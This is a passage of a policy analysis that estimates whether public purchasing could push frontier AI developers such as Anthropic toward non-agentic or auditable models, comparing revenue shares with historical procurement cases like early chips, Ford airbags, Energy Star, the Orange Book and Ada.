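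The share depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February, and $500 million is 3.6 per cent of that. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the share 1 per cent. Against the $68 billion annual rate, the share is 0.7 per cent.

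The higher figure of 3.6 per cent would still be right if public sales had grown as fast as Anthropic's other sales since February, which is possible because public-sector recurring revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. But the executives assumed in their forecast that the Pentagon's measures would not stand, and the company has since lost military work, so a share of about 1 per cent seems more likely. Some public use may also be hard for Anthropic to see, since nearly half its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

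The accounts also show that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company accepted this loss to keep its private customers, and it was more than the company had expected to earn from the public sector in a year. Its five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Each paid nearly $1.7 billion on average, more than four times what all public bodies together would have paid over the same period at the forecast rate. If one of those five wanted a non-agentic model, it would have a better chance of getting it than a government would.

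### What governments pay

American federal agencies were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2026, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). The Open Contracting Partnership says they "committed" $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. If this covers three full years, the average is about $1.9 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the 2026 contract total.

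The Partnership gives no source for the $5.6 billion and does not define an AI project. "Committed" could refer to a contract's ceiling (the most that agencies may order under it), an obligation (an amount the government has bound itself to pay) or an outlay (money it has paid). A contract with a ceiling of $200 million might lead to orders worth $20 million, and only the orders produce revenue for the supplier. If the $5.6 billion includes ceilings, real spending was lower. Much of it may also have gone to other kinds of supplier, since AI projects include software that sorts satellite images.

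Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts. If federal AI spending had quadrupled to $7.5 billion a year and all of it went to Anthropic and OpenAI, it would be about 7 per cent of their combined revenue at the current rate. This is a generous upper limit, since Anthropic expected only about $500 million from the whole public sector.

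Some of the most visible federal deals bring suppliers almost no revenue. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, negotiates prices for the whole government through a programme called OneGov. Developers have sold AI to agencies for an introductory price of $1. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey expects these contracts to move to commercial prices through 2027. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OneGov had saved agencies more than $1.6 billion by August 2026, and that officials had agreed to extend some deals and were negotiating new ones.

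A contract priced at $1 cannot meet the first threshold. The supplier has almost no revenue to lose, and it loses money on the deal because it still has to pay for computing. It presumably accepts because it hopes to win paying customers later, and the government can threaten to make that less likely. But the government has used its bargaining power to get a low price when it could have asked for a different design. It will have another chance to ask when the supplier moves to commercial prices, because agencies will then have to decide what they are willing to pay for.

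Requiring non-agentic AI would itself reduce how much the government spends with the developer. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. According to a McKinsey estimate in Blake's report, agents use between five and 30 times as many tokens per task as basic chatbot queries. If a government department would have spent $3 million on agents, the same number of tasks done as simple queries might cost between $100,000 and $600,000. This would save taxpayers money but make the government a smaller customer. The government would also have to pay staff to carry results from one step to the next, and none of that money would go to the developer.

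### The thresholds with real figures

Applying the thresholds to Anthropic requires its margin. PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment data, estimated its gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 per cent. The prospectus gives a similar result, with computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of the year leaving 45 per cent of revenue. The margin on an extra sale could be higher if part of that computing went on research. The company's adjusted operating margin was only 15 per cent in the third quarter, but that figure also deducts costs that one more customer would hardly change. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter, but for the same reason the company may still profit from each additional sale.

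At a 44 per cent margin, public revenue of $500 million leaves Anthropic with $220 million a year. If public buyers still accounted for 3.6 per cent of its revenue, they would bring in about $2.4 billion and leave it with nearly $1.1 billion. Whether a separate version is profitable depends on what the buyer has asked for.

Switching off tools, limiting the number of model calls and keeping logs mostly takes staff time. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year and had 5,300 employees in September, so an employee costs it roughly $1.2 million a year. A team of 50 would cost about $60 million, well within the $220 million, so Anthropic would probably make a version with these changes.

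A separate model with a different training objective would cost nearly $900 million a year if it took 5 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill, which was running at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The likely public margin would cover only a quarter of that, although the most optimistic one would cover all of it. Public money is therefore least likely to pay for this condition, which is the one that addresses how a model acquires goals.

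The company might be more willing to pay because of how investors value revenue. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its current annualized revenue. If investors valued public revenue at the same multiple, $500 million of it would add more than $15 billion to a company's worth, and a fixed cost of $900 million would be small by comparison. But they would apply the same multiple to lost private revenue, so the limit on a redesign would not change.

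Under that limit, with a public share between 0.7 and 3.6 per cent, even a free redesign would pay only if Anthropic lost less than 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of its private sales. Removing agency would almost certainly cost it more. In February, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion of its $14 billion a year, or about 18 per cent. If a redesign ended those sales and changed nothing else, the loss would be roughly five times the highest limit and 24 times the lowest.

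The 18 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high. Some programmers would keep paying for a model that only answers questions, but sales to companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models would also fall. Customers could leave quickly. Many pay by usage and have no multi-year commitment (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing capacity whether it uses it or not. OpenAI, which has put more emphasis on agents that help customers automate their work, would welcome these customers.

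Computing shortages weaken the buyer's position further. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply, and in the third quarter it paid extra for computing on short contracts. A developer short of computing that refuses a public contract can sell the same capacity to another customer or buy less of the expensive short-contract computing. It then loses much less than the 44 per cent margin that the thresholds assume.

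### Pooling the purchases of several countries

If Anthropic's private revenue is about $67 billion a year and a redesign would lose 18 per cent of it, governments would have to spend more than $12 billion a year with the company to make the redesign worthwhile, even if the redesign itself cost nothing. The American government could afford that sum, which is little more than 1 per cent of its contract spending, but it has no obvious use for that much non-agentic AI.

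Several governments could combine their leverage by adopting the same purchase condition. The Open Contracting Partnership reports that the United Kingdom awarded AI contracts worth £1.17 billion (roughly $1.5 billion) in 2025, double the 2024 total. Adding the American average of $1.9 billion gives about $3.4 billion a year. Even if Anthropic had won every contract, that would be less than a third of the amount needed.

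The British total consists of 521 contracts worth about £2.2 million on average. The government would have to use the same specification for hundreds of its own purchases before it could pool its demand with other countries. Each country would also be tempted to leave the group, because its agencies could then buy the more capable agents while the others paid for the redesign.

If governments took two years to negotiate a joint agreement, they could also end up with a smaller combined share of the supplier's revenue than they had at the start. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next, which is more than the two governments' combined yearly spending on AI. Their share would be less likely to shrink if private demand levelled off, and Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Pooling would still help governments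 get a separate version of the product, because that depends on how much they spend rather than on their share of revenue. If three governments each spent $300 million a year on the same specification, the supplier's margin would be about $400 million, enough to cover the fixed cost in the invented example.

### Reaching contractors and universities

A government can also extend the condition to organisations that depend on its money. For example, it could require contractors to use only non-agentic AI on public work, or attach a similar term to university research grants. Contractors would have a strong reason to agree. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A company would not give up a large public contract to keep a service that makes up so little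 of its spending, although it would lose the work that the agents did.

During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's finance chief warned that losing customers in this way could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $5 billion, for example, would be about 10 per cent of the company's likely revenue that year. That is much more than public bodies pay it directly, but a redesign that lost 18 per cent of private sales would still leave the company worse off.

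If the condition covers only public work, a contractor can use the non-agentic version for its government projects and agents for everything else. Demand for that version rises, but the main product does not change. To affect the main product, the government would also have to tell contractors what AI to use in their private business. That is closer to regulation than to purchasing, and contractors would have good reason to challenge it. Universities pose a similar problem, since a researcher may have one grant with the condition and another without it.

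### Buying from smaller suppliers

The same public spending has much more influence on a small company. Suppose a firm selling evidence-review software has revenue of $20 million, of which 60 per cent ($12 million) comes from health agencies. Its margin is 50 per cent, and making the product non-agentic would cost $3 million a year. The margin on its public sales is $6 million, which easily meets the first threshold. The firm would gain from redesigning its main product even if it lost nearly 75 per cent of its private sales. The same $12 million would be less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

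Such a firm might not maintain a separate version for its private customers either. They bring in only $8 million, and maintaining two products could easily cost more than the firm would lose by selling everyone the non-agentic one. Private hospitals that buy evidence-review software would then get the non-agentic design without asking for it.

Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the General Services Administration, which buys centrally for American agencies, signed the contract with a Maryland software firm in October 2026. The firm will give government customers significant discounts until September 2028. A small supplier that gives up margin this way has less left to pay for a redesign. If a discount cut the health agencies' payments from $12 million to $8 million, the evidence-review firm would have only $2 million left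 after the $6 million cost of serving them. A non-agentic product would cost it $3 million, so it would do better to refuse the condition.

The main limit is that most small suppliers do not train their own models. The evidence-review firm can remove tools, restrict permissions and open its code to inspectors, but it rents the model from a frontier developer and cannot change what training rewarded. If it asked the developer for a differently trained model, it would be in the health agency's position, with even less money to offer. A specialist that trained its own model would face much higher costs. At $12 million a year, the firm's health-agency customers would need about 18 years to match the 300 million Canadian dollars that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

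## Historical cases in which public orders changed a technology

In the mid-1980s the American government ordered 5,000 Ford cars with airbags, equal to about 1.4 per cent of a year's sales of the models concerned. By 1995 almost every new car in the country had airbags. The case is relevant to AI because a public share of about 1 per cent looks far too small to make a frontier developer redesign its model. Moreira Tomei and colleagues rely on the Apollo programme, where the public share was much larger. How much a buyer of AI can learn from such orders depends on why the suppliers followed the government's lead.

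### Chips for Minuteman and Apollo

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of semiconductor. Before chips, manufacturers wired separate parts together. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first chip in 1958, without government funding. Private buyers were sceptical, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's part in the industry. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. The early chips were slow and sold for many times the price of the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

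In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer would use chips, and the US Air Force soon took the same risk by choosing them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that autumn for 13 custom circuits for the missile. According to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips by 1965.

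The military required low weight, low power consumption, few failures, and operation in extreme heat and radiation. Chips improved reliability because they reduced the number of parts that could fail. In 1961 an engineer at Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components. If each chip or component had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance of at least one failure would be about 8 per cent with 8,500 parts and 0.6 per cent with 587.

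The government was almost the only customer for two years. The figures below are from Slomovic, except for private purchases, which are the difference between the first two columns. The figures for 1962 to 1964 are partly estimates.

| Year | All chip sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Private purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
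| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Government purchases rose every year, so the government's share fell only because private purchases grew faster. Prices fell at the same time. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average chip at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. A weaker source, a history of Apollo quoted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, gives similar prices for NASA's basic chips, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969.

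Early orders lowered prices because chipmakers learned by producing. They made hundreds of identical circuits on each silicon wafer and threw away the faulty ones, so the cost of a good chip fell as they learned to make fewer bad ones. Some orders were large for such a young industry. In April 1965, BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported a $16 million order from a division of North American Aviation, about a fifth of that year's total sales. The government also wanted a second company to be able to supply each chip, which spread the know-how. Competition also helped lower prices, and by May 1964 Electronics (1964) discussed whether a price war had broken out.

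Suppliers had to invest heavily in a product with no private market, but the government shared the risk by paying high prices for the first chips and making payments while work was in progress. It had already paid about twice the private price for semiconductor devices in the middle and late 1950s. In *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, Radack, Cohen and colleagues write that the Pentagon influenced chip design in the 1960s and 1970s because it was a major buyer that paid extra for early access.

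Research subsidies are another possible explanation. The American National Academies cite an estimate that the government directly or indirectly funded 40 to 45 per cent of the industry's research between the late 1950s and early 1970s. However, a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Slomovic, found that defence-sponsored projects had produced almost none of the major inventions. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the chip at Fairchild Semiconductor, thought that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment* (1964), he also credited the military with providing a market. It is hard to separate the two effects, but a subsidy alone would not have given the factories so much practice.

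Some military chips later went straight into civilian products, but more often the suppliers used what they had learned to design new chips for commercial customers. Those customers wanted small, reliable electronics as much as the Air Force did, once the price was low enough.

### Five thousand Fords with airbags

In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to protect people automatically in a crash. Carmakers could have met it with airbags or self-fastening belts, and nearly all of them had planned to use belts. Airbag suppliers were already running out of contracts. Peck supported airbags despite opposing the rule, and he looked for another way to keep them from being abandoned.

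*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbag regulation, traces the purchase to an idle pilot plant that Ford was still paying for. Ford's director of safety engineering, Roger Maugh, suggested using the plant, and he and Peck worked out a plan for the General Services Administration to invite bids for 5,000 compact cars with a driver's airbag. The government announced the plan in April 1983 without mentioning that it had a supplier waiting. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader instead traces the purchase to a 1982 meeting at which he says he persuaded the head of the purchasing agency to buy some cars with airbags. General Motors opposed the specification, as Nader wrote at the time, and only Ford bid.

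The order cost Ford little. NHTSA paid the extra cost of the airbags, about $5.3 million for the fleet. That total is based on an estimate of $1,050 a car in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Ford also had much of the design already. Its engineers adapted several key components from a 1981 experimental programme, according to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the cars.

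The government's airbag cars were Ford Tempos. Forecast sales for 1986 were about 350,000 Tempos and near-identical Mercury Topazes. Ford was making a separate version with airbags and could leave the rest unchanged. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Elizabeth Dole, then Transportation Secretary, hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone and private businesses to buy them for their fleets.

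A few businesses did. Nader reported that the insurer Travelers had bought almost 2,000 of the cars by 1986, and that three other insurers had bought a few hundred each. This was well short of the 35,000 that Ford had hoped to sell with the help of private fleets. Ordinary buyers showed even less interest when Ford offered the airbag as an $815 option. Time reported in 1987 that only 2 per cent of the 189,000 Tempos and Topazes sold that model year had one. Albaum's count is lower, at 1,453 cars by 1 May 1987, but it seems to leave out the insurers' fleets. Dealers were part of the problem, since none of the 45 that Nader's group asked about safety options mentioned the airbag.

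The government ordered another 1,500 cars in 1987, for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). By then a new safety rule was changing Ford's plans more than the government's orders were. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that Peck's cancellation was unlawful, and Dole issued a replacement rule in July 1984. The new rule would phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year and require it in every new car from the 1990 model year, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws. Ford had agreed to supply the government's cars after the court's ruling, three months before Dole issued the new rule.

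The rule still let carmakers choose belts, and Ford initially did. Its motorised belts added about $150 to the cost of a car, while it charged $815 for an airbag. NHTSA estimated that a driver's airbag would cost $220 at high volume, but carmakers needed a reason to produce that many. In March 1987 the department gave them one by agreeing that, until September 1993, a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary belt for the front passenger would count as meeting the rule. Ford had told Congress that with this concession it would make closer to a million airbags a year than half a million.

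Chrysler announced in May 1988 that it would make airbags standard, and Ford followed a month later. More than 500,000 cars sold in the 1989 model year had a driver's airbag. The next year the figure was 2.3 million, or 27 per cent of new cars.

Economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston (1995) attribute the growth to private demand. They found that people became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Albaum objects that this ignores the years when private demand was low and only government action kept the industry going. He had worked for an insurer that campaigned for airbags, so he was not neutral, but the 1987 sales figures support him on this point.

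By March 1989, airbags in the government's cars had gone off in 126 crashes, and none of the drivers had been severely injured (Roberts, 1989, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*). But Mercedes-Benz had made airbags standard on all its American models by 1986, when it expected to sell 85,000 cars. Nader put the number of American vehicles with airbags at nearly 300,000 in early 1988, most of them Mercedes, so the 6,800 Tempos in federal service made up about 2 per cent. The federal order probably mattered more for keeping a mass-market carmaker in the airbag business until the rule made high volumes worthwhile.

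### Computers that switch to low power

At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the office lights went off automatically when people left, but the computers stayed on. Asking staff to switch them off made little difference, the agency's Energy Star manager told the trade publication GCN in 1993 (retold in a GCN retrospective, 2007). Energy Star, a voluntary programme for computers that the agency launched in June 1992, addressed this by having idle machines switch themselves to low power. Manufacturers could put a logo on products that qualified.

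On 21 April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard. The Federal Register text, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), describes the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment and therefore able to "greatly accelerate" the move to energy-efficient equipment. It does not give the government's share of sales, which could have been small even for the largest buyer. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, the requirement applied to personal computers, monitors and printers bought after 18 October. Until then, federal computer managers had paid little attention to energy.

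Suppliers had six months to comply, but many had started before the order. *Asleep on the job* reports that the EPA had already persuaded 18 companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, to improve their desktop equipment. The technology was also available because, as the EPA notes in its history of the programme, manufacturers were adding power-saving features to laptops to extend battery life. Using the same idea in desktops cost them little.

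This is why manufacturers could change their main products without making a separate version for the government. Few private buyers had asked for a computer that used less power when idle, but they had no reason to avoid one. It worked just as well in use, and anyone who disliked waiting for it to wake up could turn the feature off. The feature became normal on office computers during the 1990s. When the EPA estimated the possible savings, it had assumed that Energy Star machines would take two-thirds of the market by 2000.

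It is hard to say how much of this the order caused. The 18 companies had agreed to change without it, so its main effect was probably to speed them up and bring in the others. The condition also allowed exceptions for products that were harder to change. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* told buyers who needed a very fast printer or a high-end computer to buy one without the label if no Energy Star model was available.

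### A cheap feature or a coming law

None of these orders required a supplier to give up much private business. The table below compares them with a purchase condition that would require Anthropic to remove agency from its main model.

| Order | Public share | Who bore the extra cost | Private buyers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1962 | All sales of a new product | Government and suppliers | Interested only at a lower price |
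| Airbags, 1985 | About 1.4% of the models' yearly sales | Government | Few would pay $815 |
| Energy Star, 1993 | Unknown, but the largest single buyer | Suppliers, though the cost was small | Mostly indifferent |
| Frontier model without agency, 2026 | About 1% of Anthropic's revenue | Undecided | Many pay for the agency |

The share of revenue that must come from public orders before a company will redesign its product depends on how many private sales the redesign puts at risk. In 1962 there were no private chip sales to lose. Energy Star put so few private sales at risk that even a tiny public share could have been enough. The airbag order fell short of the threshold, but it didn't need to meet it because the government paid for a separate version. Ford changed its main products later, for other reasons.

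Energy Star needed no law because the feature was so cheap, but the airbag cost about 9 per cent of the Tempo's base price, and the order alone did not create a market. More than two years after the first deliveries, almost no private buyers wanted one. European countries did not require airbags, and carmakers there still expected 40 to 50 per cent of new cars to have one by 1995. But European demand took off only in the early 1990s, after the American rule had helped to put millions of airbags on American roads, so Europe does not clearly show that airbags could have spread without a law.

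No small order in these cases changed an expensive feature without a law behind it. A large order did so for chips, but the government had to buy nearly all the chips sold for two years.

Restrictions on tools and permissions cost suppliers little, much as Energy Star did. A condition on the training objective is closer to the airbag case, but much more expensive. If a separately trained model cost nearly $900 million a year, as in the estimate for Anthropic, a government that covered the cost would pay about 170 times as much each year as NHTSA paid for its fleet, before adjusting for inflation. For non-agentic designs to spread as airbags did, the government would probably also need a forthcoming law that gave developers a reason to prefer them.

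### The orders that people forget

People who look for precedents tend to find successes, because historians are more likely to record purchases that changed an industry than purchases that changed nothing. For example, if governments tried to change 20 products and succeeded with three, but historians wrote about only the three successes and one of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 75 per cent when the true rate was 15 per cent.

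The history of the chip also includes several failed military programmes. The US Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a project to shrink circuits and automate their assembly, which worked but was obsolete by the time it ended in 1953. The Army then spent $26 million on small electronic modules, mainly at the electronics company RCA, and the Air Force backed an approach called molecular electronics. None of these became the industry's standard, and the integrated circuit did not fit any of the programmes. They were research contracts more than purchase conditions, so they are not exactly comparable to the Minuteman order. Still, the Army's modules failed even though the government was buying between 35 and 48 per cent of all American semiconductors while the project ran.

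The Pentagon tried to steer chip design again in 1979 with a programme for very fast military circuits. Its position was much weaker than before, because the government's share of semiconductor sales had fallen to 12 per cent by 1977. Intel refused to take part, and other companies stayed away because of the specialised designs and possible secrecy rules. The programme met its early technical goals, but by 1988 it had cost almost $1 billion and only one aircraft was receiving the new chips. Slomovic still expected the participants to use similar technology in their commercial products.

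In the less successful half of the airbag programme, NHTSA paid for kits to retrofit police cars with airbags. The kits went into 539 cars, but retrofitting never became a normal way to get an airbag. On the day Clinton signed the computer order, he also ordered agencies to use more alternative-fuel vehicles, which remained a small part of the American market for decades. They could be harder to refuel, and drivers noticed this drawback more than computer users noticed a low-power mode.

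The people who tell these stories often took part in them, which adds to the bias. Nader says that an order he had lobbied for started the competition over airbags, and companies and agencies have similar reasons to emphasise their own part. Large samples of public purchases are a better guide to how often such orders work.

### Removing something that private buyers want

Chips made electronics smaller, airbags added protection, and Energy Star reduced the power that idle computers waste. Switching off a model's tools is just as cheap as adding a low-power mode, but Energy Star is a poor precedent for changing a main product because its low-power mode ends when the user comes back to work. A ban on agency applies while the user wants work done, and it removes the ability to carry out long tasks, which is a large part of what frontier developers sell.

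An exception like the EPA's for high-end machines would also be a bigger problem with AI. Few federal employees needed a computer more powerful than any Energy Star model. If agencies could buy an agent whenever a non-agentic product was too slow or limited, many could justify one, and the condition would apply mainly to purchases where agencies didn't want an agent.

Airbags are a better precedent for a change in private demand. Buyers who had ignored the option in 1987 were asking for it a few years later because survivors were telling their stories on television. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags crashed head-on in Virginia, both drivers walked away, and Chrysler advertised the crash across the country. Non-agentic AI is unlikely to get such publicity, since its benefit would be preventing harm that people would never see. A disaster caused by an agent could also increase demand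 for non-agentic AI, but buyers might ask for safer agents instead.

The early chip orders are most relevant to a specialist such as LawZero, which has no established private business to protect. A government could be the only customer for its first products and still spend relatively little, as the US government did when it bought $4 million of chips in 1962. But those chips later became cheaper than the parts they replaced, as well as smaller and more reliable. A non-agentic predictor would need a comparable advantage, such as more accurate probabilities, for private buyers to choose it over an agent. Further orders would help less than they did with chips, because copying a model gives its developer no practice in building one.

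The closest parallel is the earlier switch from germanium to silicon in transistors. In the 1950s most transistors were made of germanium, which handled high frequencies better than silicon at room temperature. The armed forces insisted on silicon because it worked over a wider range of temperatures, but its poorer performance at high frequencies was a real disadvantage for private buyers. Texas Instruments sold the first silicon transistors in 1954, and the government bought more than a third of all semiconductors for most of the next decade. Even so, production of germanium devices stayed ahead until 1966. Silicon overtook germanium after the integrated circuit arrived, because it was much better suited to making chips, which private buyers wanted.

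## Historical cases in which suppliers did not follow the public buyer

By the 1980s the American government no longer dominated the electronics market as it had when chips were new. It still used purchasing requirements to try to influence how the computer industry secured operating systems, which language programmers used for defence software, and how computers from different makers exchanged data. By the end of the 1990s it had abandoned or replaced all three requirements. They failed partly because the government made up a small share of the market, and partly because it tested products slowly and gave its own agencies easy ways to avoid the rules.

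### Security ratings for commercial computers

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. At its Pentagon data centre, for example, programmers cleared only for Secret material were to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Operating systems of the time could not reliably keep the programmers from reaching that data. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

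The panel assumed that the government would pay for research and then order secure systems from contractors. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, finds the panel's report "surprisingly silent" about computer companies that built for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. In the late 1970s the Defense Department changed its strategy to account for these companies. It would publish security criteria, and companies would submit their existing products for a rating.

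The department's computer security centre, part of the National Security Agency, published the criteria in August 1983. People called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The lowest class, D, was for products with minimal protection. The table shows the other classes with Lipner's counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | What it required | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
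|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Individual logins, records of who did what, and no leftover data in new files | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory controls | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | A better-structured system and, at A1, a formally verified design | 3 | 12 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who can read it. From B1 upwards, the system also enforces mandatory controls. These prevent someone with a Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file, even if the owner wants to share it, and stop a program that has read Top Secret data from writing to a file that people with lower clearances can open.

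The security centre expected companies to reach C2 quickly, add mandatory controls and then move to the higher classes. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems were rated B2 or above.

### What the evaluators checked

The Orange Book is the closest precedent for auditable AI, meaning AI that an outside party can inspect well enough to check a stated property. A company submitted its product to a team of evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres. For class C2 or B1, the company had to provide a user's guide to the security features, an administrator's manual, test documentation and a limited description of the design. The evaluators then decided whether the product met the class's requirements.

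The first results surprised some suppliers. A 1982 draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. According to discussions at the time, the problem was that deleting a file often left its contents on the disk, where the owner of a new file might be able to read them. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system down too much. A competing product did prevent it and received C2 at about the same time.

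Other disputes were about what terms meant. C2 required access controls on "named objects", such as files and programs, but it was unclear whether a channel that two programs used to exchange messages counted as one. In 1988, an entry in an online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The book's writers had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant by such terms, but other people carried out the evaluations. The final text also left out the 1982 draft's examples of real systems for each class, so evaluators had no examples to compare a product with.

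By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents even for C2, because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Suppliers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not help the developers. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft, reports that suppliers found the official procedure for interpreting the criteria opaque and one-sided.

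Evaluations were slow, and the centre completed only 20 in its first seven years, partly because few companies sought the higher ratings. Each rating applied to one version of a product, and the company kept developing new versions while the evaluators worked. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 and received a C2 rating for it in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. A customer who insisted on the rated version would soon have been buying the previous generation.

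A government that required audited AI would have the same problem more often, because frontier developers release new models several times a year. If an audit took 18 months and a developer replaced its model every six, the developer would have released three newer models by the time the audited one passed. The developer could shorten the delay by letting auditors observe the model during training, but it would then have to agree to the audit before it knew whether the model would sell.

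### Why the most secure systems found few buyers

Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, but gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. The centre had expected commercial customers to want mandatory controls, but those customers did not use them.

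The controls were also hard to work with. A Navy research laboratory tried them in a military message system and found the system almost unusable. If an officer reads a Top Secret message and then writes a harmless reply about lunch to a colleague with a lower clearance, the system cannot tell that the reply is harmless. It has to block the reply or let a specially trusted program make an exception. The system needed these exceptions to be usable, but each one weakened the mathematical argument that it was secure.

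Government customers had little obligation to buy these systems. In 1987 a federal committee issued a binding policy, "C2 by '92", but it required only agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. In 1992 just six products of any class completed an evaluation. The annual number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline.

The policy eventually had an effect, because most suppliers had their standard operating systems rated instead of making a separate version. It became hard for government customers to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 rating. The features that C2 required are common today, although Lipner leaves open whether suppliers would have added them anyway. As with Energy Star's low-power mode, private customers had little reason to avoid these features.

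The American centre evaluated only American suppliers' products, so other countries set up their own ratings. At the end of the 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its main European rival. By 2015, 17 countries were evaluating products under it and nine more accepted the results. At first the scheme kept the requirement for extensive design documents. Then independent researchers began looking for security flaws in commercial products and found that rated products were no harder to break than others.

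Member countries concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and replaced them with narrow tests of specified features. In 2014 the American part of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost.

This is discouraging for auditable AI, because a condition on the training objective needs the same kind of design evidence that the Common Criteria countries gave up on. But most of the rated products were at C2 or B1, where the requirements for sound design were modest, so their failures are little evidence of what a thorough inspection at A1 could achieve. Too few products reached A1 for anyone to compare their record with the rest of the market.

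### The Pentagon's own programming language

The Defense Department created the programming language Ada in the 1970s as a common standard for software in weapons and other critical military systems. Ada's strict rules catch mistakes that many other languages allow. If a programmer defines altitude and speed as different types of number, for example, the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, rejects code that adds them.

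The US Department of Defense made the programming language Ada compulsory for new software in 1987, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Congress then required Ada by law for all the department's software from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. The department also used Ada to get its programmes to adopt modern software engineering.

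An inspector could check compliance with the Ada requirement by opening the source code, so it was far easier to test than an Orange Book class. But using Ada did not determine whether the software was good. The department had specified something easy to check instead of the reliability it wanted. A limit on the number of model calls has the same weakness.

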